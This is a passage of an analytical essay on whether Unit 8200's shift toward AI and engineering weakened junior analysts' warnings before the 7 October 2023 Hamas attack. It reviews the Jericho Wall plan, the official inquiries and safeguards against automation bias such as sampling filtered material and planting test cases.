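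Some invented numbers show why such a route matters. Suppose four superiors stand between an analyst and a commander, each passes on half the warnings they receive, and the commander acts on half of those that arrive. About 3 per cent of the analyst's warnings will lead to action. With the earlier values of 100 for B and 2 for C, the analyst should speak up only if the danger is at least 64 per cent likely. Going straight to the commander raises the chance of action to 50 per cent. Even if annoying four superiors raises C to 8, the threshold falls to 16 per cent.

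The advantage shrinks when everyone in the chain believes the same thing. A commander who is sure that Hamas wants quiet may reject the warning as the four superiors would have, though he would do so sooner. The unit's commander can also lose the argument with more senior officers, as Ben-Porat did in 1973.

An informal route is also easy to lose, because it depends on commanders who make time for junior staff and on analysts who know they will. It leaves few records, so no one can say how often analysts used it before 2021 or how often it worked. The former officers described it after a national disaster, when the past may have looked better than it was.

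### A critics' office with too much to read

There is better evidence for the decline of the devil's advocate office than for the decline of direct warnings. According to INSS, the 2023 book's chapter on the flood of digital information found that the office was falling further behind the organisation it was supposed to criticise. The office was smaller and had fewer resources, which had always made it hard for its staff to go through all the material and specialise in each subject, and the growth of data made this worse. The staff were also falling behind in technical skill while others increasingly trusted "quantification and automation".

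The book came out in early 2023, months before Hamas attacked, so hindsight cannot have shaped it. Aman's director wrote the introduction and gave its authors an award for creative thinking, so they were not hostile outsiders. Senior officers had a published account of the weakness before the attack. The account rests on the judgement of insiders and does not measure how many assessments went unchallenged.

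Each of these gaps lowers the chance that a dissenting view will be heard. If the office can examine 100 assessments a year in depth, it covers 10 per cent of Aman's output when Aman produces 1,000, but only about 3 per cent when software helps Aman produce 3,000. The office can choose the most important assessments to examine, but it needs to know a subject well to choose correctly.

Critics who lack technical skill can question an analyst's reasons for writing that Hamas is deterred, but they have more difficulty challenging a program's score. To do that, they need to know what data the program used and what it could not recognise, and the book describes algorithms as a "black box". Without that knowledge, they can only say that they distrust the score, which is unlikely to persuade a commander who trusts it.

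Tamir Hayman, a former director of Aman, turned the office into a civilian body. Civilians do not depend on the officers they criticise for promotion, but they may have less influence over them.

### The reorganisation of Unit 8200

In the best-known account of the changes in Unit 8200, three unnamed informants told the Washington Post that the unit put more emphasis on engineers and cut Arabic specialists under Sariel and other intelligence leaders. They said it also removed several leaders whom it considered resistant to AI and disbanded some groups that did not work on data mining. One informant said that 60 per cent of the unit's staff held engineering and technical jobs by 7 October 2023, twice as many as ten years earlier.

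Ynet's *'Man replaced by machine'*, an Israeli summary of the investigation, takes this to mean that the percentage doubled. If so, everyone else's share fell from about 70 to 40 per cent, but their number may not have fallen. If the unit grew by 75 per cent over the decade, it would have had as many people outside engineering as before. The other informants' claim that the unit cut Arabic specialists therefore matters more than the percentage.

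Sariel was also in command for less than three of those ten years. When he took over, the unit had been experimenting with data science for more than seven years. Former officers say he sped up the change, but he did not start it.

The sources for the changes differ in strength:

| Change | Who reported it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Aman begins to give up some translators | A named intelligence researcher | 2022 |
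| The devil's advocate office falls behind its material | Three named authors with access to Aman's documents | Early 2023 |
| Engineers and technicians reach 60 per cent of Unit 8200 | One unnamed person | After the attack |
| Unit 8200 cuts Arabic specialists, removes leaders and disbands groups | Three unnamed people | After the attack |
| The "culture of warning" erodes | Two unnamed former senior leaders | After the attack |

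The claims most directly about junior analysts in Unit 8200 thus come from anonymous sources who spoke after the attack. They had good reason to stay anonymous, since Israeli law makes it a crime to describe military technology without approval. But some may have lost arguments over AI and be inclined to blame it for what followed. Ynet reports that the unit has since tried to recruit more Arabic-speaking analysts, including some to evaluate AI systems. This supports the claim that the unit had too few, though Ynet's report also relies on the Post's sources.

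### What the changes could do to a warning

If the claims about Unit 8200 are true, cutting language specialists would have made speaking up harder, because it left fewer people to notice a danger and fewer still to back up a colleague who had noticed it. For example, if each specialist independently has a 10 per cent chance of spotting a certain sign, the chance that at least one of 20 specialists spots it is 88 per cent, and the chance that at least two do is 61 per cent. With ten specialists, those chances fall to 65 and 26 per cent. Halving the staff therefore reduces the chance that anyone notices the sign by about a quarter, but reduces the chance that a second person also notices it by more than half.

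An analyst without an ally is easier to dismiss and takes a greater personal risk, so h falls and C rises in the earlier formula. Real specialists talk to one another and share beliefs rather than working independently, so the actual effect could be larger or smaller.

Moving the unit towards engineering could also change what counts as a good argument. An experienced listener may know that a man sounds frightened, or that he rarely calls his brother at night. An engineer may reasonably ask how often such signs have come before an attack, and the listener may have no figure to offer. Engineers can take human warnings seriously, and their questions may expose a weak one. But if commanders expect a score as evidence, a listener has to work harder to be heard.

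Removing leaders could have made dissent seem riskier to everyone who saw it happen. Ynet writes that the unit dismissed officers who were critical of AI, while the NZ Herald says only that it removed leaders "considered resistant" to it. Some may have moved to other posts. A commander is entitled to replace managers who obstruct a reform, and an objection to AI is not a warning about Hamas. But a junior analyst might not have made that distinction, and the removed leaders may have been the most willing to hear a warning based on human judgement.

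Disbanding groups would have weakened direct warnings by separating analysts from the commanders who knew them. A direct warning works partly because the commander knows the analyst and remembers whether their earlier worries were justified. An analyst who moves to a new team has to build that trust again. Almost any reorganisation would cause this harm, whether or not it involved AI.

Confidence in the technology could have made junior analysts less likely to be heard even where the staff stayed the same. A commander who trusts what the sensors show has less reason to make time for an analyst who says something is missing. Blaise Misztal, an American supporter of Israel's use of AI, received a briefing from Israeli military intelligence in 2021. He recalled that the officers believed their sensors gave them "a very good picture" of events inside Gaza. After the short war with Hamas that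 year, he said, all the senior commanders wanted to talk about was "the world's first AI war". His account carries some weight because he speaks under his own name and favours the technology.

Two people told the Post that former commanders met to share their worries about a "religious attitude toward AI" in the unit. If former commanders doubted that Sariel would welcome their concerns, a young analyst had even less reason to expect him to listen. But they may also have spoken to him directly and failed to convince him.

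### The case for Sariel and the army

In the Post's investigation, neither Sariel nor the army answered the charge that his reforms weakened the culture of warning. Ynet reports that Sariel resigned, citing his responsibility for the intelligence failures before 7 October, but a commander can accept responsibility for such failures without agreeing that AI caused them.

In Sariel's defense, by the time he took command, the unit was collecting far more messages than its staff could read, and keeping every Arabic specialist in the same job would not have changed that. His book's story of the study partner who raises 24 objections also shows that he wanted people to challenge the machine. The former officers complain that the unit he built made such challenges harder, whatever he intended.

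Technology can also bring analysts closer to commanders. Kuperwasser reports that during its reforms before 2007, Aman introduced an electronic system that sent assessments and raw material to decision makers almost at once and let decision makers at every level communicate directly with analysts. Such a system gives analysts a better chance of being heard without going over a superior's head. But it can also send commanders so much other material that they don't read a warning.

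The older routes had produced little open dissent even before the rise of AI, as the seldom-used memos show. The former officers add that Unit 8200 had an informal practice that did work but later lost it. Their main example is an experienced analyst, known as V., who had uncovered Hamas's battle plans but could not get a meeting with the unit's top commanders in time.

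## The warnings before 7 October 2023 and the part automation played

V., a non-commissioned officer in Unit 8200, began warning in 2022 that Hamas was preparing to invade. The former officers say she was not heard because the unit had too much faith in technology. But several of the people who dismissed the danger had seen her warnings or Hamas's plan themselves and did not believe them.

### The plan known as Jericho Wall

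Israel had parts of Hamas's plan years before it had the version called Jericho Wall. Al-Araby Al-Jadeed's *رئيس فريق التحقيق بوثيقة "جدار أريحا" يقرّ: فشلنا في فهم حماس*, which relays findings broadcast by Israel's Kan, dates the first intelligence about a plan to break through the Gaza Division's defences to 2016 and 2017. In 2018 Israel obtained a version that set out the idea with few operational details. Information about it reached Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu that year, according to Ynetnews' *'Jericho Wall'*. The army gave orders to study the threat, but no significant preparations followed. Israel Hayom, summarising Shin Bet's inquiry, reports that the agency received the plan in 2018 and again in 2022.

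The detailed version of the plan arrived in the spring of 2022, in March according to The Jerusalem Post and in May according to Ynetnews. In May the Gaza Division's intelligence staff circulated an analysis with maps and a description of the expected attack, according to *رئيس فريق التحقيق بوثيقة "جدار أريحا" يقرّ: فشلنا في فهم حماس*, a longer version of the Kan material in the Palestinian newspaper Felesteen. The plan went to the heads of Southern Command, Aman and the Operations Directorate. They did not know about the earlier versions, so they treated it as new rather than as the latest stage of a plan Hamas had been developing for years. Sources told Ynetnews that Southern Command might have asked for more troops if its commanders had known this history.

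The Operations Directorate discussed the plan twice in 2022 and took no further measures. Most of the senior officers involved thought the plan described the forces Hamas hoped to build, not an attack it was ready to carry out. In November 2022 a Southern Command summary gave one page out of about 60 to the possibility of a large attack above ground, and called it a "raid". The command's most extreme planning scenario had several dozen attackers crossing the border at six to eight points, while on 7 October thousands crossed at more than 100 places.

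Herzi Halevi, who had previously headed both Aman and Southern Command, became the army's chief of staff in January 2023 and visited Southern Command that month. No one there mentioned Jericho Wall, and he says he learned of it only in late October.

Software is hard to blame for any of this. People had read, analysed and discussed the plan, and the warning faded as officers changed posts and no new intelligence revived it. Better software might even have helped by finding the 2018 version when the 2022 one arrived. According to the Jerusalem Post, the army's investigators thought specialists who stayed longer in their posts would have been more likely to connect the two.

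### V.'s messages

V. studied Hamas's exercises on her own initiative and followed conversations about killing everyone in certain Israeli villages. *Israeli Intelligence Misses Again* (Harding, 2024) describes a non-commissioned officer, evidently V., who told her commanders in July 2023 that Hamas intended a massacre in the communities near Gaza. She wrote three warnings in six months. According to Hanauer and Connell, a lieutenant colonel in intelligence answered V.'s warnings with "It sounds imaginary to me".

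In September V. sent another warning to the Gaza Division's intelligence officer, whom the Jerusalem Post calls Lieutenant Colonel "A." After Israel's High Court allowed publication, Walla's *סא"ל אריה עמידרור היה קמ"ן אוגדת עזה ב-7 באוקטובר* (2026) named the holder of that post as Aryeh Amidror and said he rejected the idea of a Hamas raid despite receiving warnings. The Jerusalem Post's account is unclear on whether he kept V.'s warnings from Aharon Haliva, Aman's director, or passed them on vaguely on 3 October.

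In late September or early October, V. also emailed the division's intelligence chief and other senior intelligence officers. She wrote that Hamas forces had practised the attack and would know what to do when ordered. "It is no longer a plan only on paper," she added. She also used the biblical image of a watchman who blows a horn because the sword is coming.

The Jerusalem Post describes a calmer exchange, in which V. did not "jump up and down" about a sudden threat and agreed with the lieutenant colonel to keep discussing the matter. She may have been more restrained in their conversations than in writing. Her e-mail was plainly an urgent appeal, so mild wording does not explain its failure. But it gave no date for an attack, which made it easier for readers to put off a response. IDF intelligence has stressed that V. never came close to predicting when Hamas would attack.

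Her position also counted against her. She was a non-commissioned officer in a unit that mainly collected intelligence, and she was challenging the Research Division, whose analysts were supposed to be the experts on what Hamas intended. Testimony to a later inquiry identified only two or three junior people in Aman who insisted that Hamas could carry out the plan.

### Other warnings that summer and autumn

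Weeks before the attack, Unit 8200 produced a separate report entitled "Detailed End-to-End Raid Training". It described an exercise in which Hamas practised capturing a mock Israeli outpost, and it warned of plans to take 200 to 250 hostages, close to the 251 people Hamas took on 7 October.

Harding relays two accounts of what happened to the report. Junior intelligence staff in the unit say they alerted senior officers to it and got no response. IDF sources told Kan that the unit drew no clear conclusions and did not send the report to the highest-ranking officials. On 1 October a junior intelligence officer in the Gaza Division found the report and recognised its importance, but discussed it only with other junior people.

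This case fits the former officers' complaint better than the handling of Jericho Wall does. Harding cites a former Unit 8200 official who suggested that the unit had come to care more about developing technology and adding information to a shared pool than about analysis. In such a unit, staff can finish their job by making a report available, and nobody has to make sure a commander reads it. That could explain why an officer had to find the report independently, but not why that officer then kept the finding among juniors.

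Throughout the year before the attack, the soldiers who watched the border through cameras reported to their superiors that Hamas was practising attacks on tanks, trying to disable cameras, and using drones, vans and motorcycles near the fence. The soldiers later said their superiors had ignored them. Hanauer and Connell blame an overly hierarchical culture that stifled dissent, especially from the women who served as observers and analysts. No published account says that machine output displaced the observers' reports.

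In the weeks before the attack, officers also set up "red teams" to challenge the army's assumptions, including its view of the mass protests along the fence, which Hamas used as cover for planting explosives. The teams had to ask whether Hamas was really deterred and wanted a long-term arrangement with Israel. At the end of September they largely agreed with the prevailing view, reporting that Yahya Sinwar was acting pragmatically and did not want a war. Their next conclusions were due in November.

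The red teams' answer matters because their job was to find fault with the assessment. If overload had been the main problem, officers given time to think about the question should have had more doubts. The red teams may have relied on the same filtered intelligence as everyone else, but Aman already had the plan and V.'s analysis of it.

### The false alarm that was nearly right

Unit 8200 warned of danger in April 2023. Hamas did not attack, and the army came to regard the alert as a waste of resources. The Jerusalem Post reports that Israel learned only during the war, from captured documents and prisoners, that Hamas had nearly launched mass invasions in April 2022, October 2022 and April 2023. Ynetnews reports that Hamas came close at least twice.

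V.'s colleagues had judged her warnings partly by the fact that nothing had happened since she began making them. They were treating a called-off attack the same as one that was never planned. The two look alike from the outside, but analysts can learn much more from a called-off attack about what the enemy may do next.

The mistake affected how Aman interpreted the phones that Hamas activated just before the attack. By 5 October Hamas had switched on about 45 communication devices, compared with 38 during the 2022 holidays and 37 during Ramadan in 2023, according to Israel Hayom. The earlier activations reassured officers because no attack had followed, but they should have been worried, because Hamas had considered attacking both times.

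A simple rule for estimating chances from very few cases shows how much the error could matter. If *k* of *n* past episodes were serious, the rule puts the chance that the next one is serious at

(k + 1) / (n + 2).

An officer who counted both earlier activations as harmless would put the chance at 1 in 4, while someone who knew that real preparations lay behind both would put it at 3 in 4. The correction makes the sign alarming rather than reassuring, although two cases are too few for a reliable estimate and serious preparation does not always lead to an attack.

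As in 1973, people, not software, misread the precedents, though a program trained on Aman's records would probably have made the same mistake.

### The last night

Five warning signs reached Aman and Southern Command on the evening and night before the attack, according to the IDF's inquiry into those hours. They included the activated phones and suspicious movements in Hamas's rocket force. Officers found an innocent explanation for each. Similar signs had appeared before, and Hamas could have been preparing for an Israeli strike, since leaks from an Israeli cabinet meeting had suggested that Israel might assassinate Hamas leaders.

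| Time | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|
| About 9 p.m. | The IDF learned of unusual activity in Hamas's communications network | Israel Hayom |
| About 1 a.m. | Shin Bet's southern region reported signs of preparation for an attack but judged that Hamas did not want a fight | Israel Hayom |
| 2.30 a.m. | Shlomi Binder, head of the Operations Division, heard of the activity from his Shin Bet counterpart and ordered two drones to look; one malfunctioned and the other took off too late | Ynetnews |
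| 3.03 a.m. | Shin Bet warned the IDF, the police and the National Security Council of a possible offensive action | Israel Hayom |
| 4.30 a.m. | Shin Bet's director met his regional heads; the agency sent a special team south | Israel Hayom |
| 6.29 a.m. | Hamas attacked | |
| 7.16 a.m. | The Operations Division declared a national emergency | Ynetnews |

Halevi and Yaron Finkelman, by then head of Southern Command, discussed the signs overnight and left the alert level unchanged for the 671 soldiers with the Gaza Division. Binder had never heard of Jericho Wall, and his briefing covered a scenario with at most two small infiltrations and 70 attackers. The reports he received conveyed no urgency, so he scheduled a General Staff assessment for 8.30 a.m.

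The 3.03 a.m. message was the most explicit warning of the night, and was prompted by a Shin Bet tool that had picked up signs of Hamas activity. It said that Hamas's network was active in several brigades and that this, together with other indicators, might point to an attack. It also said that Shin Bet lacked details about the activity. In this case people gave too little weight to an alarm raised by software, which is the opposite of assuming there is no threat because software has raised no alarm.

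The army also held back for fear of exposing intelligence sources. Hamas watched Israeli movements, and a sudden change on the border could have revealed that Israel had discovered the activated phones. Under the earlier rule, an alert is worthwhile if the chance of attack exceeds F / (F + M), where F is the loss from a false alarm and M the loss from a miss. Suppose M is 99 and F is 1 when troops are recalled for nothing. The army should then act on any chance above 1 per cent. If the recall would also sacrifice a source worth 9, F rises to 10 and the threshold to about 9 per cent. A commander who put the chance of attack at 5 per cent would act in the first case and wait in the second.

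The IDF's investigators concluded that the army could have improved its readiness without compromising its sources. In terms of the formula, commanders had overestimated F. Ynetnews also reports that the investigators thought a single authority with the full picture would probably have issued an alert.

### What the official inquiries found

The published findings mostly blame a mistaken belief about Hamas and the failure to act on available intelligence. Several also cite the army's dependence on technology or its lack of cultural expertise as lesser causes.

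According to the IDF's intelligence inquiry, published in February 2025, the belief that Hamas was deterred went back at least a decade. Krämer (2025), in *IDF admits grave failures ahead of October 7 Hamas attacks*, reports that nobody had discussed the question "what if we're wrong?" The Jerusalem Post's account comes closest to supporting the claim about automation. IDF intelligence said that many of its newer officers had excellent technical training but too few understood committed Islamists, and that many analysts and collectors could examine tiny details but could no longer see a long-term plan.

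The separate inquiry into the last night dealt more directly with information overload. Investigators found that abundant information had blurred the division of responsibility between collectors and analysts. They also found that staff working remotely over encrypted systems had turned intelligence centres into intermediaries that passed material along instead of analysing it. This finding supports the view that digital systems weakened warning, but it concerns sharing and communication, not software that scores or filters intelligence.

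Shin Bet published its findings soon afterwards. The agency had never turned Jericho Wall into a scenario that Israel should prepare for, so its staff did not connect the weak signs of summer 2023 with the plan. It called this one of the main reasons for the failure. It also admitted a shortage of human sources in Gaza, too few competing assessments and weaker internal oversight. Its summary does not list automated analysis as a cause.

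Shin Bet claimed that it had not considered Hamas deterred. This seems inconsistent with its 1 a.m. judgement that Hamas did not want a fight, although an agency can think an enemy is undeterred and still doubt that it will attack that week. The claim also helped Shin Bet in its dispute with the army over who was to blame.

Yossi Sariel attacked the army's inquiry in a speech at a meeting of 600 commanders in early 2025, according to Yehoshua's *October 7 was not an accident*. He admitted his own failure and asked for forgiveness. He then called the disaster "a disease that spread through the military" and said the inquiry had never asked how it spread. He accused the army of blaming the lower ranks for failures, although everyone takes credit for a victory.

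In his main example, which was operational, Sariel said that Sinwar would have called off most of the attack if he had seen Israeli tanks on the border and drones in the air, and that the army had enough evidence that night to send both. This is plausible, since a modest precaution requires less certainty than a war alert. The example also shifts attention from Unit 8200's failure to warn to other people's failure to respond. In Yehoshua's account of the speech, Sariel did not address the charge that his reforms had weakened the unit's analysts, but he did point to a 148-page report on the unit's mistakes and urge the commanders to read it.

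Other former officials had similar doubts about the inquiry. Tamir Hayman, a former director of Aman, said it had explained what happened but not why.

In November 2025 a committee under retired Major General Sami Turgeman reported on the quality of the army's inquiries, after reviewing 25 of them and interviewing 80 officials. Lappin (2025), in *'Doctrine of deterrence enabled IDF blindness'*, says it identified six main causes, including a severely mistaken view of Gaza and Hamas and a lack of engagement with Jericho Wall. The committee said that Israel had not lacked information, and that the intelligence it had "could and should have led to an alert" if analysts had handled it properly. It also faulted Aman for failing to track Hamas's growing strength and detect its final preparations.

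Two former officers told Lappin that the problem went deeper. Doron Avital, who once commanded an elite reconnaissance unit, said the army had increasingly come to depend on technology and neglect old habits such as waking soldiers before dawn to guard their posts. Hanan Shai criticised a doctrine built around databases of targets. His criticism overlaps with the idea that targeting crowded out warning, but both men were discussing the army's whole way of fighting and gave no examples of lost warnings.

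The army created another team in December 2025, under retired Major General Roni Numa, to investigate Jericho Wall. Its mandate does not cover politicians. According to Al-Araby Al-Jadeed, the team preliminarily found that the fault lay in how Israel interpreted its intelligence, not in a lack of information, and that the belief that Hamas was deterred survived under three chiefs of staff.

The strongest official support for the automation claim comes from Numa, who said in July 2026 that he was "very shocked" to find serious people in the units who believed speech-to-text software could replace listeners. Israel National News' *This is how the intelligence failure happened* reports his complaint that they wanted a machine to do the work of an Arabic specialist who knew the culture and could interpret what he heard. His remark confirms that some people in the units believed this, but it does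 not establish how many listeners had left by October 2023, or whether any had left the desks that covered Hamas's military wing.

Numa's team had published nothing by early October 2026. In Srugim's *הבכיר הביטחוני מטיל פצצה*, Oren Solomon, a former army investigator, accuses the army of delaying the findings for political reasons. He does not prove this, but he identifies a conflict of interest. Eyal Zamir, the chief of staff who appointed Numa, headed Southern Command when the 2018 version of the plan arrived.

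On 4 October 2026 the army declared its own investigations complete. Zamir gave V. a certificate and told senior officers that the army must not allow "the suppression of critical thinking", according to JNS's *IDF chief says Oct. 7 probes concluded, vows larger military* (2026). The intelligence lessons reported in Srugim's *הרמטכ"ל אייל זמיר* define warning as the core of Aman's job and call for each level to make its own assessments, but they do not mention automated analysis.

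Israel still has no state commission of inquiry, which could examine politicians as well as soldiers. Critics quoted in Helm's *Will Israelis ever find out what failures led to October 7 rampage?* (2026) warn that evidence will disappear and memories will become confused as the wait continues.

### How much could automation explain?

The former commanders' testimony, V.'s missed meeting, and the official remarks about training and speech-to-text software all suggest that Unit 8200 valued technical skill over knowledge of Arabic and Hamas. They are weaker evidence of how this affected any particular warning. Nobody has explained publicly why V. could not see the unit's top commanders. The commanders may have been too busy with machine output, or they may have had time but thought the question of Hamas's intentions was settled.

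Let *a* be the chance that a warning reaches someone who can act on it, and *b* the chance that this person then believes it enough to act. The chance of a response is *a* × *b*.

Suppose automation reduced *a* from 50 per cent to 10. If commanders were open-minded and *b* was 40 per cent, the chance of a response would fall from 20 per cent to 4. If they were almost certain that Hamas was deterred and *b* was only 2 per cent, it would fall from 1 per cent to 0.2. Automation would remove four-fifths of the chance in both cases, but that is a drop of 16 percentage points in the first and only 0.8 in the second.

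Much of the evidence suggests that *b* was low. The lieutenant colonel received V.'s warnings and called them imaginary. The heads of three major commands received Jericho Wall, and the red teams studied the main assumption and accepted it. Accurate warnings also failed in 1973 because of a fixed belief, when no such software was involved.

But *b* was not the same for everyone. According to The Jerusalem Post, Aviv Kohavi, chief of staff until January 2023, regarded deterrence as temporary and Sinwar as highly unpredictable. Halevi never heard of the plan, so nobody knows whether he would have believed it. If a warning had reached enough senior people, one of them might have been willing to take a small precaution, such as sending the tanks and drones that Sariel described.

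Automation may also have lowered *b*. According to the Jerusalem Post, Kohavi and Netanyahu concluded after the war of May 2021 that Israel's new AI-based warfare had shown Hamas how badly and quickly Israel could hurt it. The army thought it had destroyed 100 kilometres of tunnels, but it had destroyed only about 25 kilometres of a 500-kilometre network, and Hamas came out of the war encouraged. On this account, faith in automated targeting strengthened the false belief that Hamas was deterred, which then made the warnings seem less credible. The belief was already years old, so faith in automated targeting could not have created it.

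### Telling the explanations apart

Several explanations may be true at once, and most of the known facts fit more than one. The table lists evidence that would help distinguish each rival explanation from the claim that automation crowded out warnings.

| Rival explanation | Evidence for the rival | Evidence for the automation claim |
|---|---|---|
| Officers believed Hamas was deterred | They dismissed machine findings that pointed to an attack as readily as human warnings | They acted on machine findings but dismissed human warnings of similar strength |
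| Gaza was a low priority | Junior analysts who covered Hezbollah or Iran could still get a hearing | They also lost access as machine output grew |
| Officers protected sources | They withheld mainly the signs that could expose a source | Warnings that exposed no source also went unread |
| Superiors discounted junior staff | Junior analysts were ignored just as often before the reforms in Unit 8200 | Junior analysts had a hearing before the reforms and lost it afterwards |
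| False alarms had damaged trust | Responses weakened mainly after the April 2023 alert | Responses weakened as software spread, before that alert |

On the first of these questions, the last night before the attack supports the rival explanation. Officers explained away the signs picked up by Shin Bet's tool, much as they had V.'s warnings, because they did not think Hamas wanted a fight. One night is a small sample, and officers may have taken machine findings about targets more seriously than machine findings about intentions. Reports of how Aman's commanders handled other automated alerts in 2022 and 2023 would make a better test.

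Israel had also deliberately given Gaza a low priority. Ynet's *המסמך שפרסם נתניהו עמוס בשקרים וסילופים. ואנחנו חושפים אותם אחד-אחד* reports that in April 2019 the head of the National Security Council passed on Netanyahu's instruction to keep Gaza "a secondary arena" if at all possible. Israel directed most of its intelligence resources for Gaza at Hamas's estimated 15,000 rockets. Unit 8200 concentrated on senior Hamas leaders and had a policy of not actively following lower-ranking commanders. Investigators said this left the army "deaf and blind" even while thousands of attackers used phones and radios inside Israel.

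Human sources did not fill the gap. In 2012 Israel stopped Unit 504, which runs informants for the army, from working in Gaza and left that task to Shin Bet. Some officials say Shin Bet later lost most of its informants there, while others say it still had many and cannot explain why none gave a warning. Hamas also told very few people when it would attack and never sent the order electronically, so no change to Unit 8200's software could have found it.

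These choices could still be connected to automation. Leaders who trust their sensors may see less need for spies or Arabic speakers. The Israeli journalist Yossi Yehoshua, quoted by Krämer, wrote that the whole leadership had become addicted to intelligence from advanced technology. However, the decision about Unit 504 came nine years before Sariel took command, and the Jerusalem Post reports that it was made to clarify responsibilities and avoid conflict between agencies. Minutes of the budget and staffing decisions would show whether anyone had cited better software as a reason to cut human sources.

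The handling of Jericho Wall allows a rough comparison of Aman before and after Sariel's reforms. The army gave instructions to study the 2018 version and held a few discussions about the 2022 version, but neither response led to serious preparations. If automation had been the main cause of this neglect, the army should have done better in 2018. But the later plan was much more detailed and deserved a stronger response, so the army's performance may have declined even though it neglected both versions. Comparing how the unit handled a series of similar warnings before and after 2021, including ones about Hezbollah, would provide better evidence.

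V.'s rank and unit gave superiors a reason to dismiss her that had nothing to do with software, and Siman-Tov faced the same obstacle in 1973. But if the "culture of warning" worked as the former officers remember, there should be cases from before 2021 in which senior commanders acted after a junior analyst bypassed a superior. The best support for the claim about Unit 8200 would be evidence that such cases occurred and then stopped.

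The evidence about false alarms is mixed. V.'s critics doubted her partly because earlier danger had seemed to pass, and the April 2023 alert probably added to their doubts. But the lack of preparations in 2022 came before that alert. A full monthly record of responses could separate the alert's effect from that of a gradual change in technology.

### The warnings nobody wrote

Every known warning from these years came from a person who noticed something and put it into words, so the record favours explanations in which warnings were not believed. Automation could have done the most damage by mistranslating conversations or ranking them too low for anyone to read, but the record contains nothing about such conversations.

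Investigators could look for such losses by having Arabic specialists listen to a random sample of stored Gaza calls that the software had not flagged. If one unflagged call in 10,000 concerned the planned attack, a sample of 30,000 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. At three minutes a call, ten people working eight hours a day could finish in about 19 days. If they found none, relevant calls were probably rarer than one in 10,000, though there could still be many in a very large collection.

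If investigators found calls that Unit 8200 had missed, they would still have to estimate whether the listeners it had moved or dismissed would have heard them, since even a fully staffed unit could review only a fraction of what it collected. They could check whether the calls came from phone lines those listeners had covered. The accounts published so far do not describe such a check.

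## Safeguards in the analyst's tools and reports

A unit can find out what its filter has missed by reading some of the discarded messages every day, rather than waiting for an inquiry. It can also make several other changes to its software and reports, but most of the evidence on them comes from fields other than intelligence. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 experiments with 19,774 participants. Eleven of the experiments were in healthcare, and the few in defence used tasks such as classifying aircraft and managing drones, which are easier to score than a judgement about what an enemy intends.

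### Reading a sample of discarded material

Analysts who read the messages a filter discards can find ones that would otherwise go unnoticed, such as calls that use an unfamiliar code word. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024), an Alan Turing Institute study for British intelligence bodies, warns that software for sorting intelligence may keep analysts searching one body of data while they ignore others.

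Suppose the software discards 10,000 items a day and picks 200 of them at random for a person to read. The reader should be an Arabic specialist who works from the original recordings, because a machine translation could repeat the mistake that caused the discard. For each item, the reader notes whether the software should have discarded it and, if not, what it missed.

Each discarded item has a 98 per cent chance of staying unread. If *k* of them are of interest, the chance that the sample includes at least one is therefore about

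1 − 0.98^*k*.

| Items of interest among the discards | Chance of reading at least one in a day | Chance over 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 100 a day (1 per cent of discards) | 87% | almost 100% |
| 10 a day | 18% | 99.8% |
| 1 a day | 2% | 45% |
| A single message on one day | 2% | 2% |

Sampling is good at exposing recurring faults. If the software misreads the same slang 100 times a day, an example will probably reach the reader on the first day and almost certainly by the second. But a single decisive message will probably go unread, and the reader may not recognise it even if it is sampled. For an even chance of reading it, the unit would have to sample 5,000 items a day, which at three minutes each would take 250 hours instead of 10. A unit that audits its filter by sampling therefore still needs analysts who look for danger and warn of it.

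A sample can also miss many significant messages. If the reader checks 200 of the day's discards and finds nothing significant, as many as 150 of that day's discards could still be significant, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. After 30 days with no significant finds, the upper limit falls to about five a day, provided the mix of messages has not changed.

A unit can improve its odds of catching a decisive message by drawing half the sample from phones its analysts are worried about. Suppose 500 of the discarded messages come from phones linked to Hamas's military wing. If the reader takes 100 of those at random, a decisive message among them has a 20 per cent chance of reaching a person, up from 2 per cent. The chance for messages from other phones falls to about 1 per cent. This method also requires someone to know which phones to choose.

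The reader's corrections also give engineers examples of what the filter missed, which analysts' ordinary ratings cannot supply. This requires ten hours of listening a day, more than one full-time Arabic specialist's work, and the unit may already have too few specialists.

### Planting test cases

Sampling checks the filter but not the people who review its output. To check them, a supervisor can plant items with known answers among the real ones and count how many the reviewers catch. Airports similarly insert images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. Results from baggage screening may not apply to intelligence analysis, because a gun has a familiar shape, while a coded call may make sense only alongside weeks of other calls.

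A unit needs to test for both kinds of mistake. It can plant a false alert, such as a harmless call that the software appears to have scored as a plot, and see whether the reviewer rejects it. It can also plant a dangerous call that the software appears to have marked as harmless. This second test is more important for warning and probably harder to pass. Romeo and Conti cite work by Matzen and colleagues, who found that people had more trouble noticing a target that AI had missed than a false alarm it had raised. In a study of 27 radiologists by Dratsch and colleagues, less experienced readers more often accepted an AI's wrongly high estimate of cancer risk, but omission errors were similar at every level of experience. Both studies used images, but if the same holds for intercepted calls, an army that planted only false alerts could wrongly conclude that its experienced reviewers were safe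 from automation bias.

A short series of tests can reveal a large problem. Out of 20 planted threats that the software appears to have missed, the independent reviewer in the earlier example would catch about 14 and the deferential one about three. Smaller differences require more tests, since a reviewer who catches 14 out of 20 could have a true rate between about 46 and 88 per cent. Pooling 200 tests from ten similar reviewers narrows the range to between 63 and 76 per cent, but the result describes the unit rather than any one person.

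Planted tests can also do harm. If a unit plants one a day and sees a real sign of invasion once in several years, an analyst who finds an alarming call will reasonably assume it is a test. The unit can require analysts to report every such call as real, and reveal the tests only afterwards. Someone must then stop the invented call from reaching a commander or staying in a database, where another analyst might later cite it.

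The tests cover only dangers their writers can imagine. Aman's devil's advocate office would be a good choice to write the tests because its staff already write about changes that others think unlikely.

### Training on known faults

Instructors can also use planted errors in lessons. Before analysts rely on a translation program, they can learn where to doubt it by trying it on recordings that it handles well and on others, full of dialect and slang, that it gets wrong.

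The evidence for this kind of training is mixed. Romeo and Conti describe an experiment by Kupfer and colleagues in which 93 people selected job candidates with the help of an AI dashboard. Those who knew the AI could make errors checked its recommendations more thoroughly, and thorough checking improved decisions. Stressing people's responsibility for the outcome had no significant effect on how much they checked. A sign-off rule that only reminds officers they are accountable may therefore do little to improve their reviews.

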